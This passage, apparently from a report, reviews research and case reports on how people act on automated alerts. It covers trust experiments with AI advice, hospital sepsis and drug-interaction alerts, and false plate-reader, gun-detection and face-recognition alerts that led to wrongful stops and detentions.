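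Later research has not always found algorithm aversion. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) asked 87 people to forecast a river's level and decide how high to stack sandbags. They told about half that their advice would come from an algorithm and the rest that it would come from a human expert, but everyone got the same advice. The first piece was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. All the later advice was good.

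Leffrang and colleagues' results did not confirm their hypothesis that people would turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert after the bad advice. Over the following rounds, people's use of the algorithm's advice grew more than their use of the expert's. With just over 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate initial difference. The mistake also came before anyone had learned to rely on the advice, whereas a police officer may get months of correct alerts before the first bad one.

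*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept using an engine monitor after it had failed in a simulated catastrophe. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, most of the 364 participants saw a classifier give one false alarm in 14 images. Their trust depended on when the false alarm came and how serious it was, not just on the classifier's accuracy. Earlier studies with robots had conflicting results on whether a mistake damages trust more at the beginning or at the end.

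### Recognising an error

Participants in the experiments on trust found out when the machine was wrong. Yang and colleagues told participants whether each final answer was correct, and Leffrang and colleagues showed theirs the river's actual level. People who receive real alerts often don't get this feedback, and an officer who gets a false alert may never learn that it was false.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether learning the correct answers affects how people respond to an AI's advice. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then got advice from an AI on five of them. For the first four, the AI argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, which students had originally answered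 correctly with an average confidence of 95%, the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose which students would find out the correct answer after each question.

| Share of students who accepted the AI's wrong answer on the fifth question, after a conversation with it | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who found out the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
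| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

A record of mistakes made the AI much less persuasive to students who found out the answers. Among students who did not, four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference to their reliance on the AI, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

In an earlier experiment without feedback, students had some idea that the AI was unreliable. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it was wrong at 4.0 if it had always been wrong and 3.0 if it had always been right. But on a final question they were unsure about, it persuaded 89% of the first group and 90% of the second, so their suspicion was apparently too weak to affect what they did. Even with feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of students on a question they were unsure about.

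Jones and colleagues also showed some students a single line giving the AI's answer, which is closer to a typical alert than a conversation is. With feedback, 25% accepted the wrong answer if the AI had always been right before and 6% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The single line was much less persuasive than a conversation, but again the AI's record seemed to matter only when students knew it. The low percentages shouldn't reassure a police department, because these students already had an answer they were confident in, while an officer usually has no opinion about whether a passing car is stolen until the alert arrives.

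Mistakes that people have to infer also seem to have little effect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases in which a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the participant hardly moved, which suggests that they thought the AI was obviously wrong. Participants then moved an average of 3.6 percentage points towards the AI's next recommendation, compared with 7.1 points at other times. But many of these cases came from people who seldom change their minds, and after adjusting for that and other differences, the gap was only about 0.7 points.

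People lose trust in a machine when they can see that it has made a mistake. If they have to work out that something is wrong, as the pilots did with the weather and some of the students did with the AI, they often carry on. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two groups of experiments.

But it cannot explain belief perseverance, because Ross, Lepper and Hubbard told participants plainly that their results were made up, and the beliefs survived anyway. Someone can decide that a source is worthless and still hold a belief they got from it. The experiments on trust mostly measure whether people will follow the next piece of advice, whereas a driver's release depends on whether the officer will abandon what they concluded from the last alert. An officer who learns that today's alert was false may well be more sceptical tomorrow, but that doesn't help today's driver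 if the officer still thinks there is something suspicious about the car.

Contrary information about a plate-reader alert can be easy or hard to recognise. When the dispatcher says that the owner has the car back, the officer learns directly that the alert is false. The officer learns very little from a driver who says "this is my car", because a thief might say the same. Registration papers in the driver's name are strong evidence, but their importance may not be obvious to an officer who thinks of false alerts as misread plates. After finding that the plates match, that officer may think the matter is settled and the papers can be sorted out later. No experiment has tested this, but one would expect this mistake if people must first see how information bears on an alert.

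The experiments also suggest that people in different jobs will come to trust the same alerts to different degrees. A dispatcher in Roseville who compares each photograph with the listed plate sees at once that most alerts are misreads. An officer who gets an alert, doesn't follow it up and never hears how it turned out is more like the students who got no feedback.

### How much time pressure matters

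An officer deciding whether to release someone is often under less time pressure than one deciding whether to shoot. This limits what Taylor's experiment can show about release, but it also gives officers less excuse for continuing to act on a false alert.

A little more time can help people reject a wrong recommendation. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), giving participants 25 seconds to decide instead of 10 increased their average disagreement with an AI's wrong predictions by 0.15. But Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without a countdown. Extra minutes may not help an officer who isn't looking for anything, or who spends them finding more reasons to be suspicious.

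Once a driver is in handcuffs and a second officer has arrived, the officers usually have time to read the registration papers and call the dispatcher again. If the driver is still detained hours later, split-second pressure can't explain it. Escalation, or a failure to see what the papers mean, would be a more plausible explanation, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show which is more common.

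## Field studies of alerts in hospitals

Unlike the participants in the experiments above, hospital staff respond to alerts about real patients. The alert software records when each alert appeared and what the staff entered in reply.

Researchers mainly use these records in two ways. They study the log of responses to measure how often and how quickly staff react across thousands of alerts, though the log does not show whether staff were right or what they would have done without the alert. They also compare patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert. This can show whether fewer patients died, but the alert may not be the reason, because hospitals also change their staff, guidelines and equipment over the same years.

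*Digital innovation in healthcare* shows how much those other changes can matter. It uses records of 718,000 patients at four hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service, three of which introduced a screening tool for sepsis. The odds of dying were 5% to 12% lower afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for trends that began before the tools arrived, only two of the three groups showed a significant fall.

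### Why doctors dismiss drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with another drug the patient takes. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites work by Phansalkar and colleagues in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts, with a median of 87%.

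Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, of which doctors overrode 92%. In about 60% of overrides, doctors still prescribed the drug but gave one of the two most common reasons, that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as the alert recommended. These stated reasons don't show whether all the doctors did so.

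Finding out how many overrides are right requires checking patients' records. The same review describes a similar check at a large teaching hospital, where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who dismissed all 48 would have been right about 44 times. The 92% is a share of all alerts, not of overrides, so doctors who noticed some of the important alerts would have been right in a larger share of their overrides. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to send 75% fewer alerts, which doctors accepted more readily.

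Override rates are low in some settings. In a sample of 46,212 medication alerts in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, doctors overrode 22% to 29%, depending on the type of visit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might make a common type of painkiller risky. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of them and rheumatologists 57%.

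Much of the variation in how doctors responded to the painkiller alerts seems to depend on what they knew about the patient. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had a record of using such a painkiller, but only about 4% of the rest (calculated from the study's counts). Earlier use without trouble is a reasonable ground for doubting an alert, although a patient who has tolerated a drug so far may still come to harm later.

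Hospital allergy alerts appear when a prescription matches an allergy entry in the patient's file, but that entry may be wrong or out of date. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for such entries by checking whether the file also shows that the patient has tolerated the drug. Overriding a false alert lets the patient get the right drug, but the next doctor who prescribes it will get the same alert unless someone corrects the entry.

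### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many alerts tend to pay less attention to each one, which is called alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. The work on allergy alerts describes how false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and so overlook true ones as well.

A low positive predictive value makes long runs of false alerts common. If 12% of alerts are true and each is independent of the last, the next ten have a 28% chance of all being false. If 5% are true, the chance is 60%. A nurse who walks to the bedside each time and finds nothing wrong gets the kind of feedback that made the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment stop trusting an unreliable AI.

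Up to a point this is sensible learning. It becomes dangerous when staff dismiss alerts without reading them, because they then lose the true ones along with the false. Suppose an alert catches 60% of cases and staff respond to 70% of alerts, true or false. They will reach 42% of the patients who need help. If the hospital makes the alert more sensitive, so that it catches 80% of cases, but the extra false alarms cut the response rate to 40%, staff will reach only 32%. (These figures are invented.)

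### Treating sepsis before the diagnosis is certain

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Patients can deteriorate within hours, but a laboratory may need a day or more to grow bacteria from a blood sample, so doctors often have to start antibiotics without knowing whether the patient needs them. A patient who doesn't need them still risks side effects, including a serious bowel infection called *Clostridioides difficile*.

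An early study, *Defining the impact of delayed antibiotic administration*, suggested that an automated alert could help. Among flagged patients, the death rate was 8.9% for those who got antibiotics in the 12 hours after the alert and 3.3% for those who got them in the 24 hours before it. But doctors had already recognised the infection in the patients treated before the alert, and those may have been the easier cases.

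*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that Epic, a supplier of medical record software, had provided to hundreds of US hospitals. The study covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the septic patients. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

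Even some of the true alerts came too late to be useful, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model identified only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a comment on this history, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as well as to the model's failings. It also argues that the model had learned to detect doctors' suspicions, since it did much worse on data from before anyone suspected sepsis. An alert triggered partly by a doctor's own test orders is not independent confirmation of that doctor's suspicion.

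Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. With the alert set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. True alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, which leaves ample time to examine the patient.

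Those percentages understate the workload, because the model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. If every score over the limit set off an alert, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number, but Wong and colleagues note that it does not make the alerts more accurate. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't assume that a limit chosen elsewhere will suit its own patients.

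The accuracy of these alerts is hard to measure. The 2026 study counted patients as septic only if, among other things, someone had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore make it more likely that the alert is counted as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that the new version did not add much to this problem.

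### Confirming an alert within three hours

TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, provides some of the best field data on the time to first check. Staff who receive an alert are supposed to evaluate the patient and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the system produced 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Staff entered an evaluation within an hour for 53% of the alerts, within three hours for 73%, and never for 11%. They confirmed sepsis for 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The log records when staff entered the evaluation, so they may have seen the patient well before then.

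Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7% in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it saved about one life for every 30 patients whose alerts were confirmed in that time.

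But nobody randomly assigned which alerts got a prompt response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives one reason this matters: alerts may go unanswered longest where the care team is small or overwhelmed, and patients there may do worse with or without an alert.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. It has 1,000 septic patients on quiet wards, where 12% die, and 1,000 on overstretched wards, where 20% die, and it assumes that the speed of confirmation doesn't affect survival. Staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly on the quiet wards and 40% on the overstretched ones. Of the 1,200 patients with prompt confirmation, 176 die, or 14.7%. Of the other 800, 144 die, or 18%. The differences between the wards alone produce a gap of 3.3 points, the same as in the real study.

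Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, so staffing or some other cause could explain the result only through effects that the adjustment missed. Bias could also make prompt confirmation look less useful than it is, if staff hurry to the patients who look sickest.

Confirming an alert in TREWS is also a check, because a clinician has to assess the patient and agree with the alert. The study compared early checks with late or missing ones. It did not test treating patients on the alert alone, so even if the whole effect is real, it supports checking quickly.

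### What randomised trials have found

Randomised trials avoid the problem of overwhelmed teams because they assign alerts by chance. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews two that found somewhat faster treatment. In one, with 598 emergency patients, an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In the other, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients treated within an hour rose from 60% to 68%.

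*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) found no clear benefit from a sepsis alert in a trial in four children's emergency departments. When staff had the alert, 39.0% of children with suspected sepsis got antibiotics and fluids within an hour, compared with 38.9% when staff did not have it. The margin of error was wide enough that the trial could have missed a worthwhile effect. Staff nevertheless found the alert valuable and were still using it six months later, so staff approval is not good evidence that an alert works.

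The largest of these trials is SCREEN (Arabi and colleagues, 2025; summarised in detail by Critical Care Reviews). It covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals and used a simple alert based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The alert ran silently on every ward at first. The researchers then made it visible to staff on one group of wards after another, in random order.

Before statistical adjustment, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards without them. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts. The two results differ so much partly because wards received the alerts in stages during the trial, which took place during the pandemic. In the alert group, 11.8% of patients arrived with COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the other group. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, but the apparent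 benefit depends on whether the adjustment was correct.

If the adjusted figures are correct, the hospitals prevented one death for every 206 patients screened. They also had more *Clostridioides difficile* infections, roughly one extra for every 700 patients, and more patients starting dialysis. One would expect more of these infections if the alerts led doctors to give antibiotics to more people who didn't need them.

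SCREEN also shows that staff may acknowledge an alert without checking it. On wards where nurses could see the alerts, they acknowledged them for 73% of flagged patients, but only 14% of flagged patients had a blood lactate test, a common check for sepsis, within 12 hours. On the silent wards, 10% had the test in that time. A hospital that counted acknowledgements as checks would overestimate how often its staff checked alerts.

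When fewer patients die after a hospital introduces alerts, it is not always clear that faster treatment is the reason. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports on Korean hospitals that introduced an AI warning system at different times. Among patients with sepsis, the adjusted risk of dying was 22% lower with the system. Doctors stepped up antibiotics only 2.6 hours sooner, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The system may have helped in some other way, or the hospitals may have improved for other reasons.

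*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Gallo and colleagues that compared patients whose risk scores fell just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. This design avoids comparing different years or wards. The two groups were nearly alike, except that an alert brought a nurse and a doctor together to discuss each patient above the threshold. Near the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who later needed more intensive care by 10.4 percentage points. The result applies only to borderline patients, but a quick check is most likely to change what staff do for those patients.

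### When checking first costs lives

Waiting to verify an alert before treating can kill patients if the check is slow. Suppose the TREWS estimate is entirely causal and 38% of alerts are true. If a hospital made every patient wait more than three hours for a more certain diagnosis, about 1.25 more patients would die per 100 alerts (0.38 × 3.3), while 62 would avoid antibiotics they didn't need. The delay would be worthwhile only if those antibiotics killed about 2% of the people who received them, far more than a first dose plausibly could. At a positive predictive value of 13%, the break-even figure is still about 0.5%. This calculation leaves out antibiotic resistance, but the harm from resistance would have to be very large to reverse the conclusion.

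A bedside examination takes minutes, so a doctor can do one straight away and, if sepsis still looks likely, start treatment while the slower laboratory tests run. This order follows from the theory section's formula for weighing delay against harm.

More elaborate checks may also be possible without much delay. A conference abstract, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), reports that adding a language model to an existing sepsis alert made emergency staff more willing to accept it and did not delay antibiotics.

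Doctors who treat this early will treat some people who turn out not to have sepsis. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a paging system that got more patients the recommended care within three hours. Doctors had clearly suspected sepsis in these patients, but cultures often came back negative and doctors often stopped the antibiotics early. Stopping early is the right response to a treatment that began on a reasonable guess. Hospitals schedule a review of antibiotics after the first doses so that this doesn't depend on someone remembering.

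## Case reports: how long action continued after the alert was in doubt

A patient on antibiotics gets a scheduled review, but a driver handcuffed because of an automated alert has to wait until someone learns that the alert is wrong and acts on it. Some case reports record the minute when contrary information arrived and the minute or month when the action ended, so they can show how long this takes.

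These reports vary in quality. A state inspector general investigated one of the cases below, and the UK's public spending auditor examined another. Most of the rest come from journalists working from police video, police statements and lawsuits. Many of the lawsuits' claims are still untested.

It isn't always obvious when the time to release should start. A school's security office may know that a gun alert is false while a police officer who doesn't know is still driving to the school. Here the time starts as soon as anyone handling the alert has information that contradicts it, or could find that information in material they already hold, because the delay in passing it on is often the main problem.

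In these cases, people kept acting on false alerts when a correction didn't reach them, when they had information that contradicted the alert but carried on anyway, when nobody present had the authority to stop, or when the record behind the alert remained active. Several cases involve more than one of these factors.

### The correction did not reach the person acting

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a system that searches school camera images for guns, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had a bag of Doritos. He was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice.

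Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because the school day was over. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that the police pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the Doritos bag.

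The first check came within two minutes and was correct. It didn't help Allen, because the police arrived about 17 minutes after the cancellation.

The principal missed the cancellation while trying to check the alert. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general wrote that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal also tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

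Enlarging the picture was sensible, but it was a poor check. Omnilert's monitoring team had already looked at the image and passed it on as a possible gun. A company spokesperson said afterwards that it still looked like one to most people, though Allen, who saw the picture when the police showed it to him, disagrees. The reviewers' decision was better evidence than anything the principal could make out on a small screen.

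The school system sends alerts to principals only to inform them, and its safety office decides whether to call the police, so the principal should not have made this decision. A spokesperson for the school system first said that the principal had followed protocol, and did not correct this until the Thursday after the Monday incident. The inspector general could not confirm that principals had received training before the system went live, because nobody produced attendance logs.

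Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, ten of them in the police department. The facilitator who helped cancel the alert also worked with the police, so when the resource officer called the precinct, at least one colleague had known for eleven minutes that there was nothing to respond to. The published timeline does not show anyone at the precinct asking whether the safety office had confirmed the alert.

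By then, the officers may not have known to ask whether the reviewers had confirmed the alert. They were responding to a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like something a witness has seen. An officer who knew that the report had started as a camera alert could have asked. Cancelling an alert in the software does not call back officers who are already on their way. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports another of the inspector general's findings, that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

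Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends the alerts only to its security team. Its head of school security says the district has had no false positives. He also describes phoning parents about children with toy weapons, so he probably means no false alert has led to a police response.

A correction can also fail to spread within a single organisation. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In August 2025 it began using Home Office travel records on a large scale to find claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the records show intended travel, so a family that cancels a trip can appear to have left. HMRC knew this, and in a 2024 pilot its staff first searched payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working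 in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment.

For the full scheme, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it had replaced experienced staff with temporary ones and thought the check was too complicated for them to do at the start. It suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked families to prove that they lived in the UK. People who had travelled to other European countries got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

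HMRC had opened 23,794 of these enquiries by October. In many cases it already had the contrary information on its own computers. After HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check that autumn, it automatically restored payments to about 40% of the eligible claimants by mid-November.

The scheme also looked back over five years of travel, whereas the pilot had covered only 12 months. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a mother who received a letter in October 2025 about a trip to Portugal in October 2023, which her family had booked but not taken because of a serious illness. By then, HMRC could have checked the two years since the planned trip for signs that she lived in the UK.

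The auditor measured how slowly HMRC dealt with its mistakes. By the end of October, HMRC had confirmed only about 15% of flagged claimants as still eligible, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. Of the claims it eventually accepted, it had completed 76% by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. Since HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, the last 7% took at least two months. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 13,700 families were wrongly suspended, so roughly 1,000 may have waited that long for a decision. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took, on average, to restore a payment.

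### People had the contrary fact and carried on

On 26 November 2025, San Diego police answered a call about an attempted carjacking in Golden Hill. Ten minutes later they tried to stop a red Alfa Romeo, but it fled at up to 100 miles an hour and they lost it without getting a clear look at its plate. Times of San Diego reconstructed what followed from police reports and legal claims by two of the arrested men. The city has denied the claims, so the men's complaints about police conduct remain allegations.

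A plate reader in Old Town photographed a red Alfa Romeo 23 seconds after officers tried to stop the car five miles away. A detective who had been in the chase received the picture and wrote that he recognised the car by its red paint and black tinted windows. He had no plate to compare and little else to identify the car by. The alert was therefore a weak probabilistic flag, because it picked out a type of car rather than a particular one.

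A car would have to travel at about 780 miles an hour to cover five miles in 23 seconds. For this reason, the men's lawyer says the picture showed a different car. Elsewhere in the article, he says the photograph was taken before the chase began. That would weaken his argument if the gap were ten minutes, because a fast driver could cover five miles in that time. With a gap of 23 seconds, the only innocent explanation for the match would be that the camera's clock was wrong.

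An officer in Old Town saw three men get out of the car and go into a cigar lounge. He reported that one of them fitted the victim's description, except that his hooded top was white and the victim had described a grey one. The police arrested all three and brought the victim to see them. The victim picked out Hugo Parra, a passenger, citing "the jacket and the beard" and Parra's skin colour. Parra told the police that his friend had collected him from home and driven straight to the lounge. A search of the car found no weapon. The police took Parra and the driver, Ariel Beltran, to jail.

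Beltran got out on bail the next day. He says he spent several days phoning and emailing the detective and went to the police station, but got a reply only when the case was over. According to the men's claims, there were several other plate readers along the route they had driven, and the men's phones had location data. Either source could have settled the matter in an afternoon. Parra, who was on probation, spent nearly a month in jail before the charges were dropped.

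If the times are right, they outweigh any match in the paint, because the same car almost never turns up in two distant places within 23 seconds. The reports do not show whether the detective overlooked the time or saw it and decided that the car was too good a match to give up. Requiring officers to compare the times before an arrest would address the first mistake but might not prevent the second.

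The victim's identification probably made things worse because it looked like independent support, but the police had shown him men they had already detained because of the car. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes a related argument from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) about face recognition. When software that searches for similar faces is wrong, it returns an innocent person who looks like the culprit. The police then put that person's photograph in a line-up among people chosen to resemble him, and a witness who picks him out may only be confirming the resemblance the software found.

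Reason was writing about Jalil Richardson, who lives in Charlotte, North Carolina. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in a supermarket car park and later learned it was stolen. Investigators ran an image of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Richardson as an "85% match", according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. The buyer then picked him from a photo line-up. The 85% is best read as a measure of how similar the two pictures were, not the chance that Richardson was the seller.

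Richardson spent 86 days in jail. His time sheets showed that he was at work about 400 miles away when the seller was in Jacksonville, and WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that his attorney tried for months to present them. It is unclear whether prosecutors doubted the time sheets or took months to look at them. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office says that face recognition was "certainly not the only tool" behind the arrest, but Reason could identify only one other investigative step, the line-up, which was not independent of the match.

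A milder form of the same mistake is to keep looking for proof of innocence after the evidence no longer supports the alert. In Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026), the motoring journalist Tim Esterdahl describes being stopped in Nebraska in a Range Rover on loan from its maker. An alert had confused its plate with a similar one that had gone missing in California. The officer came to think the car probably wasn't stolen, and Esterdahl showed him papers for its insurance, its ownership and his right to drive it. But the officer couldn't find the car's identification number in any police database, so he kept checking, and the stop lasted about 90 minutes.

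Nobody has ever sold or registered a car like this in the usual way, so its number is often missing from police databases whether or not it is stolen. The missing number was therefore almost no evidence of theft. Esterdahl thinks the officer did everything right, but the officer does less well under the stopping rule in the theory section. The car was parked in front of him, so another minute's delay would have done its owner very little harm even if it was stolen, while an innocent driver was sitting at the roadside on a 98-degree day. If those two harms are about equal, the officer should have let Esterdahl go once theft became less likely than not.

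Officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, recognised their mistake much faster. On 11 February 2026 they ordered a couple out of a car at gunpoint and handcuffed them. According to Carscoops, a dispatcher then radioed that the national database held no report against the plate, and an officer asked, "Are you sure?" Moments later he compared the plates and found that the car's ended in X and the stolen one's in Y. The Institute for Justice says the officers realised their error after several minutes. The officer doubted the dispatcher at first, but he also checked the plate to see who was right. He could have done this before anyone drew a gun.

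### Nobody present had the authority to stop

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She says she had never been to North Dakota. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, a Tennessee jail held her as a fugitive for four months before she went to North Dakota to answer the charges. Her lawyer eventually asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She left jail on December 24.

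The Tennessee jail was holding her for another state, and its staff had no part in the decision to charge her. Richardson was in the same position during his 33 days in jail in Charlotte on a Florida warrant. In both cases, the people who saw the prisoner every day could not withdraw the accusation, because that power belonged to officials hundreds of miles away.

Fargo's police had also misunderstood the match. According to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), relaying an ABC News report, the police chief at the time later admitted that officers thought the software had analysed the banks' security video, when it had analysed only the photograph on a fake identity card that the fraudster used. The chief pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card is not necessarily the person who used it. A better face recognition system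 would not have helped, because even an accurate match could have led the police to the wrong woman. Comparing Lipps with the woman in the video might have helped.

Lipps is suing for $10 million, alleging that her build, features and tattoos all differed from those of the woman on the video. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that she also alleges the police treated the uncorroborated match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. If the claim about the tattoos is true, the police had strong evidence against the match before they arrested her, so the time from that evidence to her release was longer than her time in jail.

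Wilkins, in *Man Trapped in Dystopian Nightmare Thanks to AI Surveillance Cameras*, identifies the Colorado driver whose plate is linked to someone else's warrant as Kyle Dausman. He has spent little time in custody, but nobody he meets can fix the problem. His local police worked out after a couple of stops that he had done nothing wrong, but they could clear him only from their own system.

Dausman tried to have the warrant corrected himself, but officials at the court in Gilpin County asked him for the suspect's name. He doesn't know it because he isn't the suspect, and no police agency would tell him because the case is still open. The only person with a strong reason to correct the record therefore lacks the name he needs to do it. Each stop may end quickly, but the next officer to receive an alert starts again without knowing what the last one found.

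### The record stayed live

Milwaukee police linked Amber Newell's truck to a homicide in which she was not involved, stopped her at gunpoint, towed the truck and kept it in storage for part of the summer of 2026. On 6 August, soon after she got it back, a plate reader flagged it again. Brookfield Police Department (2026), in a suburb of Milwaukee, says its officers heard about the alert at 4:46 pm. The alert linked the truck to a homicide suspect who might be armed. The officers found the truck on an interstate highway, made a high-risk stop and detained two people. Newell says she told them a baby and a 12-year-old were inside.

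In the police video in CBS 58's *'Constant issue'*, she tells the officers that the truck has just come out of evidence and that she has the papers. An officer replies that it is "still entered in the system as being used in a homicide". Brookfield police called Milwaukee police, learned that Milwaukee no longer wanted the truck or the people in it, and let everyone go. No published account gives the time of release.

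*New body cam video released from Brookfield police traffic stop* (TMJ4) reports that, according to Milwaukee police, staff had "inadvertently" left the alert in the system. An alert for a wanted vehicle is no longer needed once the police find the vehicle, but this one stayed active while the truck was in police storage and was still active when Newell drove it on the highway. The local reports disagree about how long that was. *Driver speaks after she was arrested twice when vehicle was mistakenly flagged* (CBS 58) says that the police kept the truck for two weeks, but *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person* (FOX6 News) quotes Newell as saying on about 7 August that the first stop had been "last Monday".

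Brookfield's police chief says his officers did not stop the "wrong" vehicle. They did stop the one in the alert, so looking at the plate could not have prevented the mistake. Newell's lawyer doesn't blame the officers either, and says Milwaukee is at fault.

But there is some reason to think they should have phoned Milwaukee first. On the video, one officer calls outdated alerts a "constant issue". If officers in Brookfield already knew that Milwaukee often left old alerts in the system, they should have given this one less weight. A possible killer on a highway is a much stronger reason to hurry than a stolen hatchback, so they would have done better to call while following the truck than to wait for an answer before going near it. The police have not said whether anyone tried to call.

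Police in Minnesota had already stopped Joel Feder, the journalist in the borrowed car, because of the same incomplete plate number that led to Esterdahl's stop. According to FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, the entry dated from 24 June 2026, and police in Plymouth got alerts for Feder's Range Rover on 26 and 28 June. On 28 June, four police cars boxed in Feder and his wife. The officers kept their hands on their holsters but did not draw their guns. With Feder's help, they found the mistake in the entry.

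Esterdahl says he was stopped after Feder's stop had made headlines. Police in one state had found the error and released Feder, but releasing him did not correct the alert, and the entry was apparently still leading officers in another state to pursue similar plates.

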